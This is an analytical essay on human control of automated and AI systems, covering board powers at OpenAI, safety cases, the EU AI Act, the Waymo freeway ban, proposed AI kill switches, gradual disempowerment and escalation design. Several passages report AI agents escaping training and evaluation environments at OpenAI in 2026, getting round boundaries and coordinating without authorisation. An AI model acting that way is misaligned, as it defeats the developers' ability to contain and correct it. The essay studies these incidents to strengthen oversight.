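The board had almost complete legal control. OpenAI was a nonprofit that owned and governed a profit-making subsidiary. Its directors had a duty to its mission, that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity, and did not answer to shareholders. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the subsidiary but had no seat on the board and no vote on who ran the company. The support of four of the six directors was enough for the dismissal.

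The directors were defeated because nearly everyone else could leave. Microsoft offered Altman a job and promised to hire any colleagues who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to go unless the board resigned. Many of them owned stakes in the company, and the dispute had put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. The directors could have stood by their decision, but the company would have had hardly any staff left.

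The board had also given the staff little reason to support it. Ilya Sutskever, a director and the chief scientist, had compiled memos about Altman's conduct. According to Tech Brew, a 2026 New Yorker investigation drew on these memos and alleged that Altman had repeatedly given low priority to safety commitments he championed in public. The board published no such evidence in the days after it dismissed him. Sutskever signed the employees' letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. The board had no successor whom the staff would accept, and it appointed two interim chief executives in three days.

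The board had also lacked information. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, which would have been too late for it to decide whether to prevent the launch.

The episode is an imperfect test of whether a board can stop a dangerous system. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded that a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety, caused the dismissal. But a board that wanted to block an important release would face some of the same people, with the same stakes in the company and the same job offers elsewhere.

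OpenAI has since given its board narrower powers that may be easier to use. In December 2023 it announced that the board could hold back a model's release even if leadership considered the model safe, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) reported. In May 2024 it created the Safety and Security Committee, which at first included Altman and only made recommendations to the full board. That September Altman left the committee. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and the committee gained the authority to delay a release.

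In October 2025, OpenAI's subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a profit-making company with a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation initially held about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft, but kept the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. Under conditions agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the safety committee belongs to the Foundation and can require safety measures, including halting a release. The committee's chair cannot sit on the corporation's board.

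These changes repair part of what failed in 2023. Fewer employees would resign over a delayed model than over the dismissal of a popular chief executive, and a committee that follows safety work all year should be ready to explain its reasons. However, the Foundation and the corporation have largely shared their directors, which weakens the separation between them. The committee's explicit power to halt also concerns releases, while the escapes of 2026 happened in training and evaluation. The September guidelines would let it read the safety case for a training run, and 日本時事新聞 reports that it oversees decisions at every stage, but overseeing a decision is weaker than being able to reverse it. For the committee to be effective during training, its charter should grant the power to halt a run as clearly as the power to halt a release.

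### The limits of boards

Corporate governance researchers Cullen and Brennan found that boards cannot control, monitor and oversee a company at once. In an AI laboratory, control in their narrower sense might mean approving a training run, monitoring might mean following its alerts, and oversight might mean asking whether the people responsible for both are doing them well.

These jobs compete for the directors' time, and doing some of them can weaken the independence that others require. Directors who approved a run are poorly placed to judge afterwards whether approving it was a mistake. If they follow alerts every day, they in effect become managers, with a manager's reasons to keep the work moving. Directors who keep their distance stay independent but know only what the managers tell them, which was part of the problem in 2023.

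A board can respond by keeping only a few decisions. It might reserve the right to halt the most dangerous runs and releases, and leave approvals to managers and alerts to safety staff. Holding a power in reserve takes far less time than approving every step, but the directors still need to know when to use it, so some information has to reach them without passing through the chief executive. The dissent reports would be a good start, since they are short and come from outside the team that wants the run. Every overridden objection and failed halt could also go to the board automatically.

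A board that reserves the decision for itself but meets every few weeks can't act in time when a run escapes between meetings, and even an emergency call takes hours. The board's role is to make sure that somebody on duty can stop the run and won't lose their job for doing so.

### Whether a safety case can refuse

A more basic objection is that the procedure may end in approval whatever the risk. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published the essay *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026). The essay criticises a scheme in which companies must argue that a model is safe to deploy, and must halt development if outside auditors find the argument unconvincing.

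Westover's central argument is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Safety cases will therefore rest on judgement calls that experts can dispute endlessly. Without clear standards to settle these disputes, companies are likely to give in to the heavy pressure they face to continue. They would then proceed much as they would have without a safety case, but with a stamp of approval.

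The essay also objects to waiting until deployment to stop a dangerous system, because blocking the release does nothing about thieves who have already stolen the model or the methods for building it. A company that plans to stop at the last moment may also find stopping harder than it expected. Outsiders can more easily trust a company that stops today than one that promises to stop later. In the meantime, Westover would prefer blunt legal limits, such as a ban on using AI models less than six months old for AI research.

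OpenAI's procedure avoids part of this criticism because it applies before and during training, without waiting for deployment, and a safety case can cover theft. The company also paused work in August and again in September, at a cost it describes as considerable. Both pauses followed an actual escape, however. They show that an incident can halt training at OpenAI, but not that a reviewer who finds a safety case weak can refuse a run that has so far caused no trouble.

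Defenders of safety cases can also reply that every alternative needs judgement. Westover's ideal is a competent organisation that continually weighs how much AI research is wise, but he concedes that legislating for this isn't feasible. A six-month delay is easier to enforce, but it applies equally to harmless and dangerous models. A written argument at least gives a dissenter specific claims to challenge and lets a later investigator see who accepted which assumption.

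The two positions are less opposed than they look if a company gives more weight to a failed review than to a successful one. A failed safety case is a strong reason to stop, because even the people who wrote it could not make the argument hold, but a successful one is only weak evidence of safety while the science of assessing these models is so young. Such a company would not increase a model's permissions merely because its case had passed. It would also tell reviewers before they begin what result would make them refuse, since anyone setting the standard afterwards could always choose one that fits the launch date.

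An internal veto cannot remove the pressure from competitors. A safety chief who blocks a run may believe that a rival will carry out a similar one within weeks, which makes it hard for anyone inside one company to answer the argument that a pause achieves nothing. OpenAI has acknowledged the problem. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company wants all developers to meet common safety requirements before they pass each new level of capability, so that each knows what its rivals must do. The proposal does not yet specify the first threshold or how a laboratory would pass it.

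## Giving regulators, courts and the public power over the system

Competitive pressure weakens a developer's internal veto over dangerous runs. A law that binds every developer can ease that pressure, because such runs would be illegal for rivals too. Outside authority also protects people who have no say inside the organisation, such as a driver who shares the road with a robotaxi or a family whose benefits depend on a risk score.

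Society has four main powers over automated systems. It can require organisations to build and staff their own controls, license activities, inspect what organisations do, and order a halt. Required controls achieve little unless somebody checks that they work. Licensing needs an authority that can refuse or withdraw permission. Inspectors need access, expertise and a way to reach someone who can act on their findings. A halt needs evidence, a clear trigger and a practical way to carry it out.

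### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, makes detailed use of the first power. Its main duties cover "high-risk" systems, including many that sort job applicants, assess creditworthiness, help decide on welfare benefits or form part of medical devices. Article 14 applies to providers, the companies that develop a system and put it on the market. They must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

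- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state

The provider can build these measures into the product or specify them for the customer to put in place. Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, has a stricter rule. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for some police, border and asylum work.

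Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the regulator. Breaches by providers or deployers can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

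These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. In 2026 EU lawmakers postponed the dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. From the later date, the vendor of a hospital's scan tool would have to provide a usable override and explain the tool's known weaknesses, and the hospital would have to have the tool overseen by radiologists with the training and authority to overrule it.

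The two articles cover much of what real authority requires, but neither specifies how much time an overseer must have. A bank could give a trained employee full authority to reverse credit decisions but only 20 seconds to consider each one. A regulator could object that nobody can oversee a system effectively in 20 seconds, but would have to win that argument case by case. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment knew that the automatic checks covered only basic functions but still missed most of the silent defects.

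### Justifying the system before adding an overseer

Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, disputes the assumption behind such laws. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made without any human involvement, some required that officials keep the discretion to overrule the algorithm, and some required human involvement to be meaningful. Green concluded from research on human judgement that people mostly cannot do what these policies require.

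If so, requiring an overseer can do harm as well as fail to help. It gives an agency a reason to adopt a system it could not otherwise defend, because a person appears to stand between the algorithm and the public. The law then helps to create a moral crumple zone, since the vendor and the agency can both blame that person when something goes wrong.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider computer-generated risk scores when sentencing, with written warnings about the scores' limits. The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis had considered such a score, and Loomis could not examine how the software calculated it because the company treated the method as a trade secret. The court allowed the scores partly because judges remained free to disagree with them. But a judge who cannot see how the software reached a score has little basis for deciding when to disagree.

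Rules against fully automated decisions can have a similar weakness. EU data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation may try to avoid the restriction by having an employee approve every decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap by ruling that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

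Under Green's alternative, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show with evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. It would then have to open that justification to public review and get democratic approval before adopting the system. For example, a welfare office that wanted software to flag possible fraud would have to test whether its caseworkers overrule mistaken flags more often than correct ones. If they don't, the office could not cite their oversight as a reason to buy the software.

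The proposal puts the burden of proof on the institution that wants the system, which also has the money and data to run the test. However, it would slow down useful systems as well as harmful ones, and elected bodies can also approve bad systems. The AI Act has similar but weaker requirements. Before first using a high-risk system, public bodies and some private deployers must assess how it may affect people's rights and describe their oversight arrangements. They do not have to prove that the arrangements work or ask the public for approval.

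If nobody demands a justification for an automated system before it is introduced, a court can still do so later. In February 2020, a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government data to flag people for possible welfare fraud. The court found that the legislation violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The legislation dated from 2014, so the remedy came years after the decision to automate.

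### Licences and inspections

A licensing requirement makes the operator show that an activity meets the conditions for permission, whereas without one an authority usually has to show that the activity is dangerous before stopping it. The authority can also grant a narrow permission first and widen it as evidence accumulates, as Utah is doing with its pilot for AI prescribing.

An authority's power over a system depends on the authority doing its own checking. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that the regulator of the 737 MAX left the checking to Boeing, and 346 people died when two of the planes crashed. The AI Act has a similar problem, because providers assess their own compliance for most of the uses it lists as high-risk. A provider that has misunderstood its system will probably repeat the mistake in its assessment.

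California does not require a licence to train or release a frontier model, but a proposed ballot initiative described by the California Legislative Analyst's Office would come close to requiring one. A new commission would issue annual certifications, which it could revoke, and could delay some expansions of an AI system's capabilities. It would also carry out audits, certify independent evaluators and issue emergency orders. Combining these powers would let inspectors act on what they find, but a company that gained influence over the commission would weaken all these powers at once.

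Inspection depends on information that the organisation may prefer to withhold. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects whistleblowers who disclose significant risks. According to the Governor of California (2025), the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that break the law. SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, they must do so within 15 days of discovering an incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

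Both reporting deadlines run from when the developer discovers the incident, which can be long after it began. OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood its significance only in July, so a deadline that started in July would not have shortened the two-month delay before it. A regulator could reduce this delay by requiring companies to report unexplained warning signs as well as confirmed incidents, though it would need enough staff to deal with many more false alarms.

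Outside experts can supply some of the skill that regulators lack, as the evaluation group METR did when it reviewed a risk report by Anthropic. California has begun to organise this work through two new laws. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Registration and expertise don't give auditors the power to stop a system, so their findings still have to reach an authority that has that power.

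### Waymo's exclusion from California's freeways

California used its licensing power to halt part of an automated service in November 2026. On 5 November, three driverless Waymo cars entered a construction closure on U.S. Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a separate incident, a Waymo car appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers slow or hold back vehicles. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from operating or testing driverless cars on freeways.

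KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that Waymo cars had also driven into construction zones before that week, on 18 May, and that restrictions and corrective measures followed. When the fault returned, the DMV concluded that driverless freeway operation posed an "imminent hazard to public safety". The recurrence was much stronger evidence than a single incursion, which might have been a rare mistake, because it showed that the company's fix had not worked.

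The DMV issued the order six days after the construction incident, which is quick for a government department but too slow to protect a road worker in front of a car. The DMV therefore could not meet the time condition for the first incident, only for later ones. Workers still needed barriers around the site and the car's own software to protect them in the moment.

MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) explains that the DMV placed the restriction on Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, which made a narrow halt possible. Waymo could still carry passengers on city streets, and EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reported that the company would continue testing with trained specialists. The restriction lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, so the DMV does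 not have to keep proving that the danger remains.

The order covered only California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), but Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). A finding by one regulator can make it hard for a company to defend the same service elsewhere, but Waymo chose to pause rides outside California and could have decided otherwise.

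A halt can also reduce safety. If the ban sends passengers back to human drivers who crash more often than Waymo's cars, it could cause some injuries as well as prevent others. But even a good average safety record across all roads would be weak evidence of how the cars behave around people working on a freeway. The DMV's decision to stop only one kind of driving was a sensible response to the evidence it had.

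### Emergency shutdown powers for AI models

A government that wants to stop a frontier AI model usually has no permit to restrict and no physical site where police can see the fault, but it may act anyway. In June 2026, the US government issued a directive to halt foreign use of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) discusses the episode as evidence that companies and the public need a more stable regulatory system. Without a procedure agreed in advance, a company cannot tell what would trigger an order or how to get it lifted.

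California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations for such a procedure on 18 November. The state would set baseline standards for AI developers and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

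The shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Johnson's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The recommendations are intended as a basis for legislation and have no legal force yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

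In Congress, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that Lieu wanted the bill passed before the new Congress meets.

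| Power | Who decides | Trigger | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo freeway restriction | California DMV | Imminent hazard to public safety | In force since 11 November |
| California's AI recommendations | State officials | Emergency in which a company refuses to contain a dangerous system | Not law |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security, consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | AI system that can cause catastrophic harm | Bill before Congress |

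In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) criticises lawmakers for not making clear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The last two questions are harder. "Shutting down a model" might mean stopping a training run, withdrawing the model from customers or halting every copy inside the company. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), other people can run copies that an order to the developer won't stop. Customers may also depend on the model. A hospital that uses it to sort urgent scans needs a warning or a replacement, just as it would if its own managers suspended the tool.

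California's trigger is too narrow if it requires a refusal. The state should also be able to act when a company has tried to contain a system and failed. OpenAI did not refuse to stop the agent that escaped on 20 September, but its automatic shutdown failed. Between May and July, the company did not yet realise it had a serious incident to contain. Waymo had not refused either; it had taken corrective measures after May.

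The federal trigger, by contrast, may be too broad. A capable model might always be able to cause catastrophic harm in the wrong hands, so the Secretary could order a shutdown at almost any time. That discretion could help in a real emergency, but it could also let a government punish a company it dislikes. A law could limit this danger by requiring written reasons, an expiry date and a quick court appeal, which could follow the shutdown to avoid delaying it.

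Even a well-written order would probably come too late to help in the first hours of an escape, so the more useful part of both proposals may be the duty to have a working shutdown mechanism in advance. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* rightly adds the question of whether anyone has tested the procedure. With a tested mechanism, the company's staff can stop the system within minutes, and the state can use its power to extend the halt or prevent a premature restart.

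### An outside supervisor with the right to stop

To let outsiders act sooner, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose placing an independent team inside each frontier laboratory, with the same access as employees and the authority to halt certain actions. Their model is bank supervision, in which a supervisor can begin with a question and move up through warnings and orders to withdrawing the bank's licence. The bank knows each step in advance, and the possibility of a severe order makes a mild warning harder to ignore.

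In the laboratory, a concern would go to a named senior person, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. The supervisor could stop any action on a short published list: starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set level of capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive. Laboratories would pay supervisors through a common fund, so that none could punish its own supervisors by cutting their pay.

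An evaluator working on site with the same documents could only publish a warning. This difference would matter most when the laboratory has heard the warning and still wants to continue. A supervisor could also act during training, before a government department had enough evidence to justify an emergency order.

A power to refuse an agent permission to operate outside its sandbox might not cover an agent that escapes without permission. The supervisor should therefore also be able to stop a run after a breach and keep it stopped until someone has established the cause.

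Rosenbacke and colleagues would start with a contract because laboratories can sign one without waiting for legislation. Bank supervision began in a similar way. When the United States had no central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, inspected members that were the subject of rumours, published its findings, and suspended or expelled any bank that failed inspection. But a laboratory facing an expensive stop could withdraw from a contract, restructure or move the work abroad. The stop would also put the first laboratory to sign at a disadvantage, so Rosenbacke and colleagues would have it take effect only after a set number had signed. They accept that lasting supervision will need a law.

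Regulators may not use the powers they have. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and raised concerns for years. It never used its strongest powers, though it used many others, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Supervisors have reason to hesitate, because a mistaken stop is expensive and visible, while a decision to wait often goes unnoticed. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose recording and reviewing decisions not to act, as well as stops. They also propose a waiting period before supervisors can take a job at the laboratory they supervise.

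The supervisor would still depend on the laboratory for information, and many people with the right expertise would be the laboratory's former or future employees. A common fund helps only if the laboratories cannot jointly reduce it, which is a good argument for a compulsory levy.

### Rules that cross borders

A national regulator can control what companies do on its territory, but AI work can move abroad and its effects can spread across borders. International rules address this, but governments usually have to consent to them first. In November 2026, after years of talks in Geneva, governments at the UN decided to draft rules on autonomous weapons. That decision does not yet bind anyone, and the United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules.

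Drafting common rules is worthwhile even without a treaty, because armies and suppliers need to know what other states consider acceptable. But a state that keeps a person in control of each attack will worry that its rivals do not, so a limit will hold only if each side has some way to check that the other is complying.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors checked compliance with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside, so inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell them apart. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent test. Two drones may have the same body and sensors even if only one needs a person's approval to fire, and a software update could remove that requirement after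 the inspectors leave.

They suggest building confidence through transparency while better verification methods develop. Britain's proposed Manchester Compact, an international agreement to keep AI under human control, could apply the same approach to AI generally.

A promise to disclose incidents would probably be the most useful part of an international agreement at first, because countries could learn from each other's failures without inspecting each other's laboratories. A general promise that people will remain in control would be much harder to check. Governments could make it more concrete by stating who in each country can halt a frontier model and when that person last tested that power.

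### How people could lose control while every system obeys

All these powers assume that public institutions will go on responding to the public. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, question that assumption. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government through many small and voluntary decisions to use AI, without any system rebelling. Chin and colleagues treat such an outcome as a loss of control for humanity as a whole. The argument has six steps:

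1. Governments, markets and other large social systems broadly give people what they want, although imperfectly. Nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems responsive in two ways. They act deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and they also have influence because the systems cannot work without their labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, the second kind of influence shrinks, and the first becomes less effective.
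4. Social systems already reward some behaviour that harms people. AI may pursue those rewards more efficiently than people do.
5. Power in one system can buy power in another, so a loss of influence over the economy can spread to politics and culture.
6. If the losses reinforce one another, people may become unable to command resources or affect outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues think this could become permanent and might even lead to human extinction.

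Government is the clearest example of the second and third steps. States need tax revenue, much of which comes from people's work, so they have a reason to educate their citizens, keep them healthy and avoid driving them into revolt. If most revenue came from AI companies' profits, a government could worry less about whether its citizens were productive. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil and can therefore depend less on their people.

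States also need people to carry out orders. Police officers and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler who angers too many of them risks a coup. Officials can question an unlawful instruction or apply a harsh rule leniently. An automated force or office might do exactly what its commander asks. An engineer would call this successful control, but it would remove a restraint on the commander.

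Suppose a government automates its tax office, its police surveillance and most of its administration. Each system follows the instructions of the agency that runs it, and someone at each agency can shut it down. Elections continue, and voters keep their formal rights. But the government no longer needs many of the officials who might have refused an order, and it can find the organisers of a protest before the protest begins. It therefore has less to fear if it ignores voters.

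Competition makes it hard to stop earlier. A company that checks everything by hand may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a state that keeps people in military or economic roles may fear falling behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues recommend laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, but expect these laws to be mostly a stopgap. Companies have more reason to evade a rule when following it costs them more money.

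### Objections to gradual disempowerment

An obvious reply is that people's democratic rights do not depend on their usefulness. Pensioners do little paid work but still have considerable political influence because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues answer that rights also need protection from people who would like to remove them. Governments have often extended rights when they needed workers and soldiers, and governments lose less by removing them when they need neither. Pensioners live in states that still depend on other people's work, so their example does not show whether rights would last in a state that did not. It does show that a group can keep its influence for decades after its members stop working, provided that the institutions around it keep working.

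Others may expect social systems to correct one another. For example, a government could tax AI companies that become too rich and distribute the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would move the problem to the state, because citizens who depend on the government for their income have less leverage over it. That risk is real, but its size depends on how the payments work. A legal right to an income, which courts enforce and no minister can suspend, creates less dependence than a benefit that the government can change every year. Broad ownership of companies might also help, although Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of English landowners, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

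People might also notice that they were losing influence and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because the economy could grow and services could improve while people lost influence. Companies that profited from automation could spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Many countries eventually restricted smoking anyway, which suggests that money can delay a public response but not that it can prevent one for ever. The example is less reassuring if a late response to automation could no longer undo the change.

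AI could also give citizens more power. A person who cannot afford a lawyer might use an AI system to challenge a benefits decision, and voters might use one to understand a long bill. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that argue for people's interests. Whether such tools shift power towards citizens depends on who controls them and whether the state has much better ones.

The comparison with oil states has weaknesses. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to hinder democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who studied a much longer period, found in 2011 that it does not generally promote dictatorship. Norway built strong democratic institutions before it became rich from oil, and it kept them, which suggests that the order of events matters. Oil states also still need people to teach, police and govern, so they do not show what happens when a government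 needs hardly any human labour.

### What evidence would help decide

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence directly. Their suggestions include tracking the shares of the economy that go to human labour and to AI, the proportion of major corporate decisions made by AI, AI's unsupervised spending, and its role in courts, policymaking and security forces. In the United States, labour's share of economic output stayed at around 60% for over a century. A sharp fall would show that one condition of the argument was being met, but not that people had lost political influence as a result. To show that, researchers would need to compare places or periods in which governments depended on human work to different degrees.

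| What to compare | Result that would support the argument | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy, as wages provide less of the tax revenue | Governments follow voters' wishes less often | Governments follow them as often as before |
| Agencies before and after they automate their staff's work | More unlawful orders take effect | Courts and auditors stop as many as officials used to |
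| Laws that limit profitable uses of AI | Companies weaken or evade them despite public support | Voters pass them and regulators enforce them |
| Decisions that AI makes for companies and governments | People rarely manage to reverse them | People regularly reverse them when they object |

None of these comparisons would be conclusive alone. A government might ignore voters because of a war or a corrupt leader, so researchers would need to look for similar changes in several countries. The evidence might also arrive late, since the effects Kulveit and colleagues predict would be clearest after a state had stopped needing most of its workers.

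For now, their account of the incentives is more convincing than their claim that the outcome could become irreversible. The incentives already exist in a weaker form, while an irreversible outcome would require many institutions to fail together. Without settling that dispute, a public body that plans to automate a job can ask whether the people who do it now ever refuse an order, and what happens when they do. A government that replaces its benefits officers with software loses people who might have refused to send thousands of unlawful demands for repayment. It could give an independent tribunal the power to suspend such demands before they go out, but only if someone has noticed that the officers were a safeguard.

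## Linking the levels so that one catches what another misses

Any arrangement with more than one level of control depends on limits passing down and information passing up. A regulator's requirements limit the permissions a company grants, and those permissions limit the settings on one person's screen. Information about errors, overrides and complaints passes up so that each level can tell whether its limits are set correctly. For example, a tribunal can suspend unlawful demands for repayment only if somebody tells it about them, and the suspension helps only if the benefits office obeys.

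Important details can get lost both when limits pass down to staff and when reports pass back up. Suppose a hospital committee bars the scan tool from reading children's scans because the vendor tested it on very few children. If the night staff see only a greyed-out menu option, someone may find a way round it when the queue is long. Similarly, a radiologist may notice three missed bleeds on scans from one scanner, while the monthly report to the committee gives only an overall accuracy of 96%. The committee should therefore tell staff the reason for a limit, and the reports it receives should include some of the original cases.

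Someone also needs to be responsible for the link between levels. Gaube and colleagues suggest that a compliance officer could monitor the communication between frontline operators and developers, which is a different job from monitoring the system.

### Four choices at each link

For each link, a designer has to decide what triggers escalation, who must respond and by when, what happens if nobody responds, and which level prevails if the two disagree. The table gives possible answers to the first three questions for the scan tool, using assumed figures.

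| Link | Trigger | Who must answer, and by when | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist to clinical lead | One confirmed missed bleed | The lead or a deputy, within the shift | Radiologists read similar scans before looking at the tool's result |
| Clinical lead to radiology committee | The tool misses more than 5% of bleeds in a month | The chair, within a week | The lead suspends the tool for the patients affected |
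| Hospital to regulator | Harm to a patient, or a fault that other hospitals may share | The regulator's duty officer, within two days | The hospital keeps its own restriction and warns other users |

The hospital cannot make the regulator answer, so the default in the last row has to be something the hospital can do alone.

A good trigger is something people can observe before they understand its cause. US stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, whether the cause is bad news or a faulty algorithm. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that exchanges set such levels while everyone is calm, so that nobody has to choose one during a crash. For an AI laboratory, "an agent has contacted a computer outside its test environment" is a better trigger than "an agent is seriously misaligned", because an engineer can often confirm the contact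 within minutes, while colleagues could debate whether the agent is misaligned for weeks.

In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI says it is developing triggers based on behaviour of this kind, including attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. Such triggers cover only problems that someone has anticipated, so staff also need a way to escalate a worry that fits no rule.

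Deadlines at successive steps add up. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag worrying activity. The 30-minute countdown for the most severe alerts begins only after that notification, so an hour can pass before anyone has to pause the activity.

The rules also need to specify who acts when an automatic stop fails. OpenAI's explanation for its slow response to the escape on 20 September was "confusion around whether it should have been stopped" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *What Would It Take to Restart?*). A simple rule would have settled the question: whoever is on duty stops the run by hand and investigates afterwards.

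### When two levels disagree

On 1 July 2002, two aircraft were on course to collide near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller ordered one crew to descend. Seconds later, the collision-avoidance system in their cockpit signalled them to climb, while the system in the other aircraft signalled its crew to descend. The first crew followed the controller and the second followed their system, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

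The rules at the time did not make clear enough which instruction took priority. Pilots must now follow the onboard system even if a controller contradicts it. The controller has wider authority, but in the last seconds the onboard system has more recent information and coordinates its advice with the other aircraft. When there is no time to consult, the instruction based on the latest information should usually prevail, even if someone of higher rank gave the other one.

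Slower conflicts need a different rule, and a sensible one is that any level may tighten a limit but only the level that set it may loosen it. A developer can then lower the spending cap a manager sets for an agent but not raise it, and the manager cannot exceed a legal cap. This rule fails where tightening a limit is itself dangerous, such as when a nurse could switch off a scan tool for a whole hospital. In those cases, the designer has to specify which restrictions each level may impose alone.

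### Stopping or continuing by default

When an alert arrives and nobody yet knows whether it is real, the system either stops or carries on. Let p be the probability that the alert is real, H the extra harm if the system continues during a real problem, and C the cost of a needless stop. If stopping in time prevents the harm, it is the better choice when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as p > C / (C + H).

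If a needless pause in a training run costs $20,000 and a breach that continues costs $5 million, pausing for alerts is worthwhile when more than about one in 250 is real. The threshold is higher in a hospital where suspending a working scan tool does half as much harm as leaving a faulty one running. Staff there should suspend the tool only if the alert has at least a one-in-three chance of being real.

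The formula doesn't account for how false alarms affect the people who receive them. If one alert in 250 is real, an engineer who gets five a night will wait an average of 50 nights for a real one, and by then may be clearing them without looking. Too many alarms at once can also hide the one that matters. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, report that operators of systems that hold ships in position described their work as "99% boredom and 1% panic". When something went wrong, many alarms sounded together and the operators struggled to get an overview.

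An automatic pause reduces this burden because nobody has to wake up to trigger it. It also puts the time pressure on the team that wants its results back, which has to show that continuing is safe. Without the pause, a worried engineer would have to make the case for stopping while the system kept running. The team will want a less sensitive trigger, so someone else should set it.

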